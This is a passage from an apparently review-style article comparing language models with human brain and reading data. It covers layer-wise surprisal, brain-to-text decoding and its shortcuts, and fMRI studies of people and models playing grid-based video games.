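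The best layer depended on the measurement. One set of stories had ordinary self-paced reading times and times from the Maze task, in which readers choose the real next word over an implausible one. The first fifth of the layers improved the fit about three times as much as the last fifth for ordinary reading, but the last fifth improved it about 20 times as much as the first for the Maze task. A refined version of the method gave smaller differences in the same direction. The researchers suggest that early layers resemble quick, shallow processing and later layers resemble slower processing that uses more context.

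This could also explain why larger models tend to predict the N400 better but reading times worse. The eyes typically move on after about 200 milliseconds, well before the N400 peaks, so reading times may reflect expectations that the brain is still refining. Readers' hidden predictions could therefore be better than their reading times suggest. As a further complication, *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) reports that deeper layers do better than shallow ones on grammatically difficult sentences.

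Riccio and Maturo point out that Kuribayashi and colleagues chose the best layer for each dataset and measured its fit on the same data. With up to 64 layers to choose from, a large model has many chances to fit well. The result still seems important for the question of similarity, but it offers less support for the idea that readers make highly accurate predictions they don't report. The early layers that fit ordinary reading best contain an unfinished prediction, which is generally less accurate than the model's final output.

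### Changes of mind between layers

A model's forecast changes from layer to layer, and these changes may resemble human effort. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) tested this with 18 language models and two vision models in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*. One task was to name the capital of a state or country whose largest city is not the capital. People asked about Illinois, for example, may think of Chicago before Springfield.

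Hu and colleagues read out the probabilities of both answers at every layer. In OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, the large city was usually more probable in the middle layers, and the capital overtook it later. In GPT-2, the smallest model, the wrong answer was more probable throughout, while in the largest, with 405 billion parameters, the right answer was. From these probabilities, they calculated how strongly a model had favored the wrong answer before switching, and the layer after which it consistently favored the right one.

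The researchers compared these and similar measures with human data. For the task about capitals, 56 people typed their answers while a program recorded every keystroke, including corrections. In another experiment, 108 people had used a mouse to sort animals into categories. Someone classifying a whale may start moving the cursor toward "fish" before turning to "mammal". The other tasks included judging logical arguments and recognizing distorted pictures.

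In many cases, the changes across layers helped predict people's accuracy, response times, and typing or mouse movements, even after the researchers accounted for either the model's final probabilities or a middle layer. Larger models predicted behavior better in some tasks and worse in others. Many combinations of model and measure predicted almost nothing, so the result is a general tendency. It does not show that any particular layer corresponds to a particular moment in human thought.

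Hu and colleagues did not test reading times, but Riccio and Maturo did. They wanted to know whether people read a word more slowly if a model settles on its probability late. For each word they calculated the surprisal s_i after every layer i, and from these a "resolution depth":

D = Σ_i v_i · |s_i − s_(i−1)| / Σ_i |s_i − s_(i−1)|

Here v_i is the position of the step between two layers, from 0 at the bottom of the network to 1 at the top, so D is the average position at which the surprisal changes. In a network with four layers, a word whose surprisal drops from 12 bits to 4 in the first step has a D of 0.125. If the same drop happens in the last step, D is 0.875, even though the model's output is the same.

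Across ten models and nearly 82,000 words, people read late-resolving words more slowly than early-resolving ones with the same final surprisal, and they also read the next word more slowly. Shuffling the order of the layers or using untrained networks removed the effect. In one dataset of news articles, where the effect was among the largest, a typical difference in D added about 1 percent to reading time.

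D improved the predictions of reading time only about 2 percent as much as surprisal did. This effect also varied so much among the eight datasets that it might not appear in a new one. For GPT-2, it came almost entirely from the news articles, and for Pythia, another model family, from a single set of stories.

If the effect is real, it could arise because readers' expectations resemble a mixture of the forecasts at different layers, or because some words take more work to predict even when the final prediction is equally good. In the second case, a reader could slow down at a word that the brain had predicted well. Riccio and Maturo propose testing this with sentences that keep a word's probability fixed but vary the amount of computation needed to predict it.

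## Decoding words directly from brain activity

Reading times and the N400 measure a person's expectations with only one number per word. The dispute about hidden predictions would be easier to settle if a machine could decode those expectations directly from brain activity. Decoders can already turn brain recordings into text, but they recover words that a person has heard, imagined or decided to type. The probabilities that the brain assigns to upcoming words are much harder to decode.

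### From brain scans to text

Going from brain activity to text is harder than predicting the activity from text, especially with a method as slow as fMRI. Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, got around this by running an encoding model on many guesses:

1. A language model takes the text decoded so far and proposes likely continuations.
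2. An encoding model, fitted to earlier scans of the same person, predicts the brain's response to each continuation.
3. The program compares these predictions with the actual recording and keeps the continuations that match best.
4. The language model extends those continuations, and the process repeats.

Suppose the text so far is "she started to" and the language model proposes "cry", "run" and "sing". If the predicted brain response to "cry" is closest to the recording, the program ranks "she started to cry" first. It also keeps some lower-ranked versions, so it can discard a wrong word later. A separate model estimates from the scans how many words the person heard. The language model provides all the next-word probabilities, and the brain recording only helps choose among the proposed words.

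Tang and colleagues tested the decoder on three people using a story about a woman who jumps out of a car. When the speaker said "i don't have my driver's license yet", the text decoded from one listener included "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". When the speaker described the sound of sprinklers at night, the text decoded from another listener was instead about a man who plays guitar and video games.

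The word error rate is the number of words one would have to replace, add or delete to get the true text, divided by the length of that text. *BrainLLM* (Ye, Ai and colleagues, 2023) reports a rate between 92 and 94 percent for the three listeners, and 96 percent when the language model wrote without brain data. The scans therefore improved the exact wording only slightly, though the decoder sometimes captured the gist.

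The decoder also worked without spoken words. In NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, participants imagined telling one of five short stories, and the researchers could identify which one from the decoder's output. When participants watched silent films, the decoder described the events in general terms. *Mind captioning* (2025) similarly uses fMRI to generate descriptions of videos that people see or recall. None of these outputs shows which word a person expects next.

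### Typing and inner speech

Meta's Brain2Qwerty decodes sentences from people's brain activity as they type. In the first version, 35 volunteers memorized short sentences and typed them during MEG or EEG recordings. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) reports that the system got 32 percent of characters wrong with MEG and 67 percent with EEG. The MEG error rate ranged from 19 percent for the best participant to 45 percent for the worst. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the version published in a journal in 2026 lowered the average MEG error rate to 29 percent.

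Unlike the first version, the second does not need the exact time of every keystroke, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. Nine people each spent ten hours in the MEG scanner and typed 22,000 sentences in total. They heard each sentence, paused, and typed it without seeing the text. Adding a language model lowered the word error rate from 55 to 39 percent but raised the character error rate from 28 to 31 percent, because the language model writes a fluent sentence even when the signal doesn't support one. For a sentence that began "cars are not allowed", it produced "had she not fallen down the stairs".

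The signal comes mainly from the motor cortex, which controls the fingers. By the time this signal appears, the typist has already chosen the word, so the decoder detects what the typist is about to type. This could be very useful to someone who can't move, but it cannot reveal a prediction that the person never tries to type.

Implants can decode words that people only imagine saying. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people with electrodes in the motor cortex. Imagined speech produced activity similar to that of attempted speech, but weaker. They decoded imagined sentences in real time from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with a word error rate of about 26 percent in the best case. They also detected some inner speech they had not asked for, such as numbers while participants silently counted shapes.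 This is closer to reading what a person hasn't reported, but people who are counting know the current number and could report it themselves.

### What the language model supplies

A decoder with a good language model can produce plausible text from a useless recording. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that this had happened in EEG research. Earlier studies had used teacher forcing during testing, which gives the decoder the correct previous words before it produces each new one. The test then becomes ordinary next-word prediction, which a language model can do without brain data.

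Jo and colleagues trained decoders either on EEG from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia or on random numbers, and tested each decoder on both. Their score was roughly the share of a decoder's output words that also occur in the true sentence. With teacher forcing, a decoder built on the language model BART scored 39.3 percent when trained and tested on EEG, and 39.7 percent when trained and tested on random numbers. Without teacher forcing, the scores fell to 13.7 and 14.2 percent, and the EEG decoder turned a review of a mediocre film into text about someone's election to the House of Representatives in 1946. A decoder built on another language model, T5, scored up to about one percentage point higher with EEG than with random numbers, so the recordings may have contributed a little.

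*Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports that several systems still depend on teacher forcing because they can't generate useful text without it.

A decoder can also use timing instead of brain activity to identify words. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) gave a network three seconds of recording from the start of each word and had it decode all the words of a sentence together. Speakers say several words in three seconds, so these windows overlap. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) showed that the network can use the overlap to infer how long each word lasted, which helps distinguish "the" from longer words. The network identified 22.3 percent of words from a set of 50 with MEG from a person who had listened to about 80 hours of speech,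 and 22.0 percent with artificial signals that had the same overlap but contained no brain activity. The same kind of control suggests that timing explains little of the first Brain2Qwerty's performance.

When Jayalath and Parker Jones decoded each word separately, accuracy on the MEG data fell to 9.5 percent, compared with the 2 percent expected from guessing. They then combined five recordings of each word and added a language model. The test used 100 short sentences that a patient might need, such as requests for help, drawn from a 92-word vocabulary.

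| What the program used | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 73.8% |
| Brain recordings alone | 74.3% |
| Language model and noise | 97.1% |
| Language model and shuffled brain data | 88.3% |
| Language model and the correct brain recordings | 36.6% |

This is good evidence that the recordings contributed information about the words. Noise made the language model's guesses worse, presumably because the program used the noise as evidence and rejected sensible guesses. But the results also depended on the language model's instructions. When these didn't mention patients, the error rate with the correct recordings was 55.2 percent. The researchers also gave the program the start time of each word and the number of words in each sentence, and they had assembled the sentences from separate recordings of words heard in other contexts.

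A decoder can also benefit from tracking a story's topic without identifying the current word. Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, separated these two effects in 49 hours of recordings from one person who read about 240,000 words. The decoder put the correct word among its top ten candidates more often than chance. Removing the electrodes over the back of the head, where the brain processes vision, cut the gain for individual words by about a third but did not affect how well the decoder tracked the story. Some of the word-level information may therefore have come from seeing the word, and that information would not be available for predicting the word before it appeared.

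### Why decoded probabilities are not expectations

Ye and colleagues came closest to decoding a full probability distribution. Their system, BrainLLM, converts fMRI scans into lists of numbers that a language model can process alongside the preceding text. The model then assigns a probability to each of its 32,000 tokens. They tested it on scans of 41 people from three datasets and compared it with a version that received scans from the wrong moments. The correct scans made the true continuation more probable than the mismatched scans did in 65 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

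The version with the wrong scans also did better than an ordinary language model, because training had adapted it to the style of the texts. If the ordinary model had been the only comparison, this improvement would have seemed to come from the brain scans.

However, BrainLLM uses scans from after the person heard or read the continuation. The scans helped most when the language model had given the text a low probability, as expected if they contain information about words the person already knows. BrainLLM's probabilities measure the uncertainty in decoding those words, not the person's uncertainty before hearing or reading them.

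The same applies to the ranked lists that other decoders produce. When the word was "night", the top five candidates from d'Ascoli and colleagues' decoder were "night", "evening", "hour", "week" and "bed". The listener had presumably heard "night" clearly. The other words were listed because the recording was noisy and the decoder had learned to place words with related meanings close together. Before hearing the word, the listener might have been nearly certain it would be "night", or might have expected something else.

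No published study appears to have used brain activity recorded before a word to estimate a probability for every possible next word, and then scored those probabilities on new text. *Brain Treebank* (2024), a collection of electrode recordings from people watching films, includes a step in this direction, a linear decoder that used activity before a word to predict with some success whether it would be a noun or a verb. But this can also be predicted from the preceding words, which is the central problem in the dispute over early signals.

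### Measuring the brain's perplexity

To measure the brain's perplexity, researchers could have people with implanted electrodes read unfamiliar text, one word at a time at a fixed pace. The fixed pace would remove the timing shortcut, and using print would remove any hints in a speaker's pronunciation. For each word, the decoder would receive only b, the activity recorded before the word appeared. A regression would turn b into a list of numbers z, and the decoder would compare z with a vector e_v for every word v in the vocabulary:

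q(v | b) = exp(z · e_v) / Σ_u exp(z · e_u)

This formula has the same form as a transformer's output layer, and Jayalath and Parker Jones use a similar one for words that people have already heard. The researchers would fit the decoder on some texts, then calculate its perplexity on the N words of other texts from q(w_t | b_t), the probability the decoder gave to each word w_t that appeared.

A low perplexity would not show that the brain predicts words, because the decoder could be predicting them instead. For example, it could infer "Holmes" from the brain's response to "Sherlock". Azizpour and colleagues removed the influence of the previous eight words from the word vectors, and the early signal hardly changed, but Schönmann and colleagues showed that removing this influence doesn't solve the problem.

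A better control would be a second decoder of the same kind, q₀, trained on a passive record c of the preceding words. This could be their word vectors, with enough noise added that the preceding words are as hard to decode from c as from the brain. The brain's advantage in bits per word would then be

G = (1/N) Σ_t log₂ [q(w_t | b_t) / q₀(w_t | c_t)]

If the average surprisal is 9 bits with the passive record and 8.5 bits with the brain recordings, G is 0.5 and the perplexities are 512 and 362. A positive G would suggest that the brain had already turned the preceding words into information about the next one. But matching the noise would be difficult, and a poor match could produce a positive G by itself.

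Subtracting the predictions of a large language model would instead test whether the brain has information that the model lacks. Readers see only the words on the screen, so a recording could add nothing to a language model that drew every possible inference from those words, even if the reader's brain predicted just as well. If the correct recordings improved a strong language model's predictions and shuffled recordings did not, the brain would have such information. That would support Jacob's view that people have excellent hidden predictions, but finding no improvement would not settle whether they do.

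A high perplexity would also be inconclusive, because electrodes miss most neurons and the decoder may be poor. Researchers could estimate how much these problems raise perplexity by running the same procedure on a transformer, after adding noise to its hidden states to make them about as hard to decode as the brain. If the procedure gave 400 for a transformer whose true perplexity was 20, a result of 400 for the brain would not show that people predict badly. A low perplexity would show that the recorded brain activity contains good predictive information, but the decoder might have corrected errors, such as overconfidence, that the brain does not correct.

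Current decoders are probably too weak for this experiment. Jayalath and Parker Jones measured 9.5 percent accuracy for 50 common words that the person had already heard. Researchers could start with a small vocabulary too. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones, 2026) proposes a measure in bits for comparing decoders with different vocabularies, though it concerns the words a user wants to communicate, not those a reader expects.

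Averaging recordings would also be less useful for expected words than for heard words. Five recordings of someone hearing "water" share a response to that word, but what the person expected before hearing it depends on the sentence, which is different each time. Repeating the same sentence would keep the context the same, but after the first time the person might just remember what comes next.

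## Brain scans of people playing video games, compared with models

Most studies of language measure a model's brain alignment on one task, such as listening to a story, and its ability on another, such as a grammar test. Video games let researchers measure both on the same task. A person in a scanner can play using a few buttons, a program can play the same game, and both receive a score. Games also require a different kind of ability, because the player has to figure out how an unfamiliar game works and then win it.

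### Learning unfamiliar games in a scanner

For *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning* (2023), Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues recorded fMRI from 32 people as they learned Atari-style games. Each person played six games with nine levels each. Players who won or died restarted the level, and after 60 seconds the next level began whether or not they had won.

The games are played on small grids, where objects appear as colored squares with abstract symbols that give no hint of what they do. Players have to discover the rules by trying things. In a game called Bait, the player must fetch a key and reach a door without stepping into a hole, and can fill a hole by pushing a box into it. In Chase, the player hunts fleeing birds, and if one of these birds touches the carcass of a caught bird, the carcass turns into a predator. Later levels add new objects and rules, so players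 have something to learn throughout.

Tomov and colleagues compared the recordings with EMPA (the Explore–Model–Plan Agent), a program that learns a game by working out its rules. The kinds of rules these games can have are built into EMPA. As it plays, it uses Bayesian inference to estimate which specific rules best explain what has happened so far, and it chooses moves by simulating their results under those rules. The rules it currently estimates to be likely are its "theory" of the game.

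The researchers found evidence of such theories in the prefrontal cortex. Changes to a theory were related to activity there and in two regions further back that process visual information. The researchers suggest that theories in the prefrontal cortex shape what the visual areas expect to see, and that errors in these expectations lead the brain to revise the theory. This is a form of predictive coding in which the brain predicts what objects in a game will do rather than words.

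### How well language models play

In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave the same games to eight language models that reason in writing before they answer. Five were Qwen3.5 models of different sizes and three were DeepSeek models. At each step, a model received the game state as text, including the score, the color and grid position of every object, and what the player was carrying. The instructions explained how grid games generally work, but not the rules of the particular game. The model's earlier reasoning stayed in its context, so it could build on it.

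The text didn't identify which object the model controlled. In one run of a game called Zelda, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote about 12,000 characters before its first move, mostly about this problem. It then chose "up", and when the dark blue object moved up, it identified that object as the player.

People won 75 percent of the levels at least once. The language models ranged from 11 percent for Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest, to 65 percent for DeepSeek V3.2. EMPA won 64 percent, and DDQN, a network that learns each game by trial and error, won 28 percent.

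These percentages are only roughly comparable. A model had to win a level twice in a row before it could advance, so a model stuck on the third level could not win the fourth. The figure for people seems to include levels they reached without winning the previous one. But people had 60 seconds per level, while the models could reason at length before every move.

Botos and colleagues also compared how many steps people and models needed to win a level for the first time. DeepSeek V4-Pro's distribution of steps was the closest to people's, at a distance of 0.28, where 0 would be a perfect match. EMPA's distance was 0.49, and the distances for DDQN and EfficientZero, another game-trained network, were above 3. But the measure excludes levels that a model never won, so a model can match people's speed while failing many levels. V4-Pro was not among the three models that won the most levels.

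The models' play looked less human after they had won a level. People took a median of 32 steps to win a level again, while the models took 45 to 88. Many of the Qwen models repeated their first winning route exactly, including detours, even when they had described a shorter one in their reasoning. The DeepSeek models rarely did this.

With written reasoning switched off, DeepSeek V3.2 fell from winning 65 percent of the levels to 18 percent, and no model won more than 31 percent.

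### Predicting the players' brain activity

For the brain comparison, the researchers gave the models the game states that each person had seen, rather than having the models play. They saved the hidden states at the last token of the input, before the model had written anything. They did this for 21 of the 32 people and with seven of the models, leaving out the largest Qwen because it was too expensive to run.

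The encoding model also controlled for the person's button presses, the game and level, and the time. The regression was trained on two thirds of each game's levels and predicted brain activity during the rest.

In visual areas, the best layers of the strongest models reached correlations of about 0.07 to 0.10. Correlations were lower in frontal, parietal and motor areas and in the striatum, a deeper structure involved in learning from rewards. Neither DDQN nor EfficientZero reached 0.015, even in visual areas. Three trained Qwen models scored six to seven times higher than copies of the same models with random weights.

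A correlation of 0.10 amounts to 1 percent of the variance. The researchers could not estimate a noise ceiling, which is the most a perfect model could explain, because no two people played these games in the same way. On the first level of Bait, 14 of the 21 people had made a unique sequence of moves by their fifth step. The scores are still in the usual range. In the angular gyrus, a parietal area, the correlation was about 0.04, about the same as Kumar's team found for people listening to stories.

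The models predict visual areas best, even though they read the game as text. Botos and colleagues suggest that the models bring broad knowledge to a new game, as people do, and that language captures much of how people perceive things. Another, simpler reason may be that the text lists where every object is, and visual areas respond to where things are on the screen. The regression had no separate features for object positions.

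The untrained copies received the same text and did much worse, so a model must also represent the positions in a usable form. DDQN and EfficientZero received the positions too, but they may have kept mainly the information that helped them choose moves. A regression on the object positions alone would show how much of the language models' success comes from tracking where objects are on the screen.

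### Why the match seems to exclude planning

Botos and colleagues conclude that the model's hidden states match the brain's representation of the current game state, and that their results do not extend to learning or planning. One reason is that they took the features before the model wrote any reasoning. This alone would not rule out planning, because a transformer can compute a lot before its first output token.

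They therefore also shortened the history of earlier game states given to the model. Halving it barely changed the scores, and cutting it to a tenth lowered them only modestly. If the match depended on lessons from earlier events, such as avoiding gold squares after dying from touching one, it should have weakened when the history no longer included those events.

Changing the hints made little difference to the fit to the brain either. One version of the instructions gave the rules of the game, and another gave only the available moves and the answer format. Someone who knows the rules can plan in ways that a beginner can't, so one would expect features that reflect planning, and their fit to the brain, to change with the hints.

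When the researchers shuffled the hidden states within an episode, a level or a game, the scores fell substantially. The match therefore depends on the moment-to-moment order of events, not only on which game is being played.

The correlations are so low that the study could have missed a small contribution from planning. It also had little chance of detecting planning, since the models play badly without written reasoning. A better test would extract the features while a model reasons and plays. But the model would soon make different moves from the person, so their games would diverge. Botos and colleagues say researchers need a way to keep the two games aligned.

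### The best players and the best brain predictors

DeepSeek V4-Pro learned at the most human-like speed, but Qwen3.5-35B-A3B predicted brain activity best in all six groups of brain regions. The Qwen model is far smaller than any of the DeepSeek models, with 35 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token.

The model's exact solve rate is unclear. It ranked below the top three models, the third of which won 55 percent of the levels, so its rate is at most 55 percent. An appendix lists 75 percent for this model and 85 percent for V4-Pro, but those rates must be calculated differently, since the appendix also lists 50 percent for the smallest Qwen, which won only 11 percent in the main results. They may exclude levels that a model never reached.

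DeepSeek V3.2 and V4-Flash won the most levels, 65 and 59 percent, but predicted the players' brain activity less well than V4-Pro and the Qwen models. Among these models, being better at the games evidently doesn't go with being more similar to the players' brains. Similarly, in language studies, reasoning scores kept improving after brain alignment had leveled off.

Differences in how the researchers measured solve rates and brain similarity may explain much of this. They measured solve rates while the models reasoned in writing, but took the hidden states for the brain comparison from models that had not written anything. If DeepSeek V3.2 wins mainly because it reasons well in writing, the brain comparison leaves out the main reason it plays well.

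Botos and colleagues did find that models whose learning speed was closer to people's tended to predict brain activity better, especially in visual areas. This is compatible with the other result, because learning at a human speed is different from winning the most levels. But with so few models to compare, the trend could depend on one or two that do badly on both measures.

### EMPA's weak brain predictions

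EMPA won nearly as many levels as the best language model, but its features predicted brain activity with correlations below 0.01. These features represent only part of what EMPA does, so the result is not clear evidence that a model can play well with little resemblance to the brain.

Botos and colleagues reused vectors from the original study that encode EMPA's current theory of the game's rules but leave out how EMPA explores, plans and acts. The theory also stays the same while objects move around the screen, whereas a language model's hidden states change with every new position. The comparison was therefore between a summary of the rules and a description of the whole scene, and most of the brain activity that fMRI picks up during a game probably relates more to the scene.

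In a simpler regression without the controls for game and level, a Qwen model still predicted brain activity about ten times better than the theory vectors. So the gap doesn't seem to come from these controls absorbing the effect of the rules, which rarely change within a level. The vectors contained some relevant information, since they predicted activity better than a layer of DDQN in 19 of 23 brain regions. This agrees with Tomov and colleagues' finding. A fairer test of EMPA would also include its record of object locations, its predicted next state and its planned moves.

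### Models that see the screen

*Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models* (Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) used the recordings of all 32 people. Its four main models process both images and text and have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two are general vision-language models, and the other two were further trained to operate computer programs. For every two-second brain image, each model received four screenshots from the person's own game.

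The researchers compared three conditions. In one, they asked the model for its next move and the reason for it. In another, they asked it to analyze the objects, threats and goals step by step and then recommend a move. In the third, the model received only the screenshots.

With either question, the correlation averaged over the whole cortex was about 0.047 for the main general model and 0.045 for the main action model. Without a question, the correlations were 0.029 and 0.027. EMPA's was 0.013. The models still had higher correlations than EMPA when the researchers compressed the models' features to eight numbers, as many as EMPA had.

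EMPA's eight numbers again covered only part of the program. They included how far the latest event differed from what the program had predicted, how much reward it predicted and whether its theory had changed. They differ from the theory vectors in the other study, but neither set describes the scene.

EMPA's disadvantage was also much smaller in a stricter analysis that corrected for the similarity between successive brain images, which can distort comparisons between models. EMPA scored 0.024, and the two main models scored between 0.030 and 0.035, depending on the layer. The two models were still significantly better, but by a quarter to a half rather than by a factor of three. Botos and colleagues applied a similar correction to all their recordings from the start.

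The extra training in operating software did not improve the fit to the brain, but it changed what the features contained. In the action model, the question about the next move contributed 26 percent of the explained variance on its own, and adding the step-by-step question made predictions slightly worse. In the general model, the two questions contributed about equally.

### Comparing the models' moves with people's

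Oota and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could predict what the person was doing from a model's hidden states. Its balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common actions equal weight, was 34 percent for the general model and 36 percent for the action model, compared with 29 percent for EMPA's features and 17 percent for chance. Its ordinary accuracy, however, was 50 and 51 percent for the two models, and always guessing the person's most common action would have scored 47.5 percent.

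The researchers also asked the models for a move twice per second of play and checked whether the person had made the same one.

| Game | Chance | General model | Action model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bait | 25% | 24.5% | 27.2% |
| Chase | 25% | 21.9% | 30.5% |
| Helper | 25% | 28.1% | 31.3% |
| Lemmings | 20% | 29.7% | 26.9% |
| Plaque Attack | 20% | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| Zelda | 20% | 35.2% | 36.1% |

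The models' moves agree only modestly at best with the players' moves, and comparison with these baselines makes the agreement look better than it is, because people press some keys far more than others. A model can therefore predict some of a player's brain activity while mostly recommending different moves. This doesn't show that the models play badly, since two good players may reach the same goal in different ways. The models never played the games in this study, so there are no solve rates to compare with brain alignment.

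### Why instructions mattered in only one study

Instructions raised the models' fit to brain activity by more than half in one study but hardly affected it in the other. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

| | Botos and colleagues | Oota and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model received | Text describing the game state | Screenshots |
| Instructions compared | Few hints, more hints or the full rules | No instructions or a question about the game |
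| Where the features came from | The end of the input | The end of the model's answer |
| Button presses in the regression | Included | Not included |

The most important difference is probably where the researchers took the features. After a model has written about a threat and chosen a move, its hidden states reflect this text as well as the screenshots. If it isn't asked a question, it may write something unrelated to the game. In the study with text input, the model had not yet written anything, so the instructions could change only how it represented the game state.

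In another test by Oota and colleagues, the correlation with brain activity depended a lot on which tokens the hidden states came from. They had Qwen3.5 reason about the screenshots before answering. With the same model and screenshots, the correlation was 0.012 at the last token of the reasoning, 0.031 at the last token of the answer, and 0.036 when they averaged the hidden states over the whole reasoning.

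The instructions also differed. Even the shortest version in *Reason to Play* listed the possible moves, which indicated that the model had to act. A model that receives four screenshots and no text has no such indication. Telling a model to play may help, while further hints may add little, in which case the two results agree.

A third possibility is button presses, which produce activity in the brain's motor areas. A model's answer may contain information about which key the person pressed. Instructions improved the action model's fit by 0.057 in the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements. This was far more than the average improvement over the cortex. When this model was asked only to name the key, with no explanation, its whole-cortex score was about 0.055, higher than with either main question.

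The general model scored only 0.029 with the same short question, so button presses can't be the whole explanation. The presence of text can't be either, because scrambled words and questions about colors gave weak results in both models. Oota and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that movement contributed. Researchers could resolve much of this uncertainty by taking features from one model before and after its answer, with the same instructions, and including button presses in the regression.

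The paper also describes its features inconsistently. According to the methods, the researchers computed new features for every brain image, but according to an appendix on decoding actions, the features stay constant within each level. If they also stayed constant in the brain analysis, the scores would show only that the models distinguish one level from another.

Both studies found that large pretrained models predict brain activity better than EMPA's features do. But they used the same recordings, so the second result does not replicate the first in new people or games. Anything unusual about these 32 players or the games could have affected both results.

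### Networks trained on a single game

Other researchers have used much smaller networks that learn one game from its images. Cross (2020) compared a network trained on three Atari games with fMRI of people playing them. Activity in the network's hidden layers resembled brain activity along a pathway from the visual areas to the parietal cortex. Cross took this as a sign that the network and the brain both turn pixels into features useful for action.

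Whether learning to play produces the resemblance is less clear. Paugam (2024) found that a network trained to classify photographs predicted the brain activity of *Super Mario Bros.* players better than a network trained to play the game, including on new levels. But the photo network had learned from far more varied images, so the difference may have come from the images rather than the task.

In *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame leads to brittle brain encoding*, Paugam and colleagues (2025) controlled for this by training networks of the same design on the same game. One learned to play, others learned to imitate people's button presses, and another learned to reproduce the photo network's features. The recordings came from five people who each played for about 15 hours in the scanner.

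The network that learned to play predicted brain activity best, but its advantage was small. A network with random weights explained about 6 or 7 percent of the variance, and training added at most one or two percentage points. Random weights scramble an image without removing all the information in it, so much of the fit probably reflects what was on the screen. The photo network, which had done so well in the earlier study, predicted brain activity no better than the untrained one.

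Skill and brain alignment rose together during training, although alignment soon leveled off. A trained network did not predict brain activity better on the levels of the game that it played well.

All the networks did much worse at predicting brain activity on two levels left out of training. Paugam and colleagues took this as evidence that the networks are not brain-like, because people cope well with new levels. The journal's reviewers questioned this. The untrained network also failed on these levels, although it had learned nothing from the other levels, so the regression may be at fault. The participants had also played the two levels, so their results there are a poor test of how people handle new ones. One reviewer added that the study doesn't compare the networks' game scores with people's, so it is unclear whether the networks had learned to play well.

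Harel (2025), in *Brittle Brain Encoding Poor Out of Distribution Generalization*, tried to predict players' brain activity from the game console's working memory. Paugam and colleagues report that this worked, though the predictions also generalized badly. The console can't play the game, but its memory contains the position of every enemy and the state of every block.
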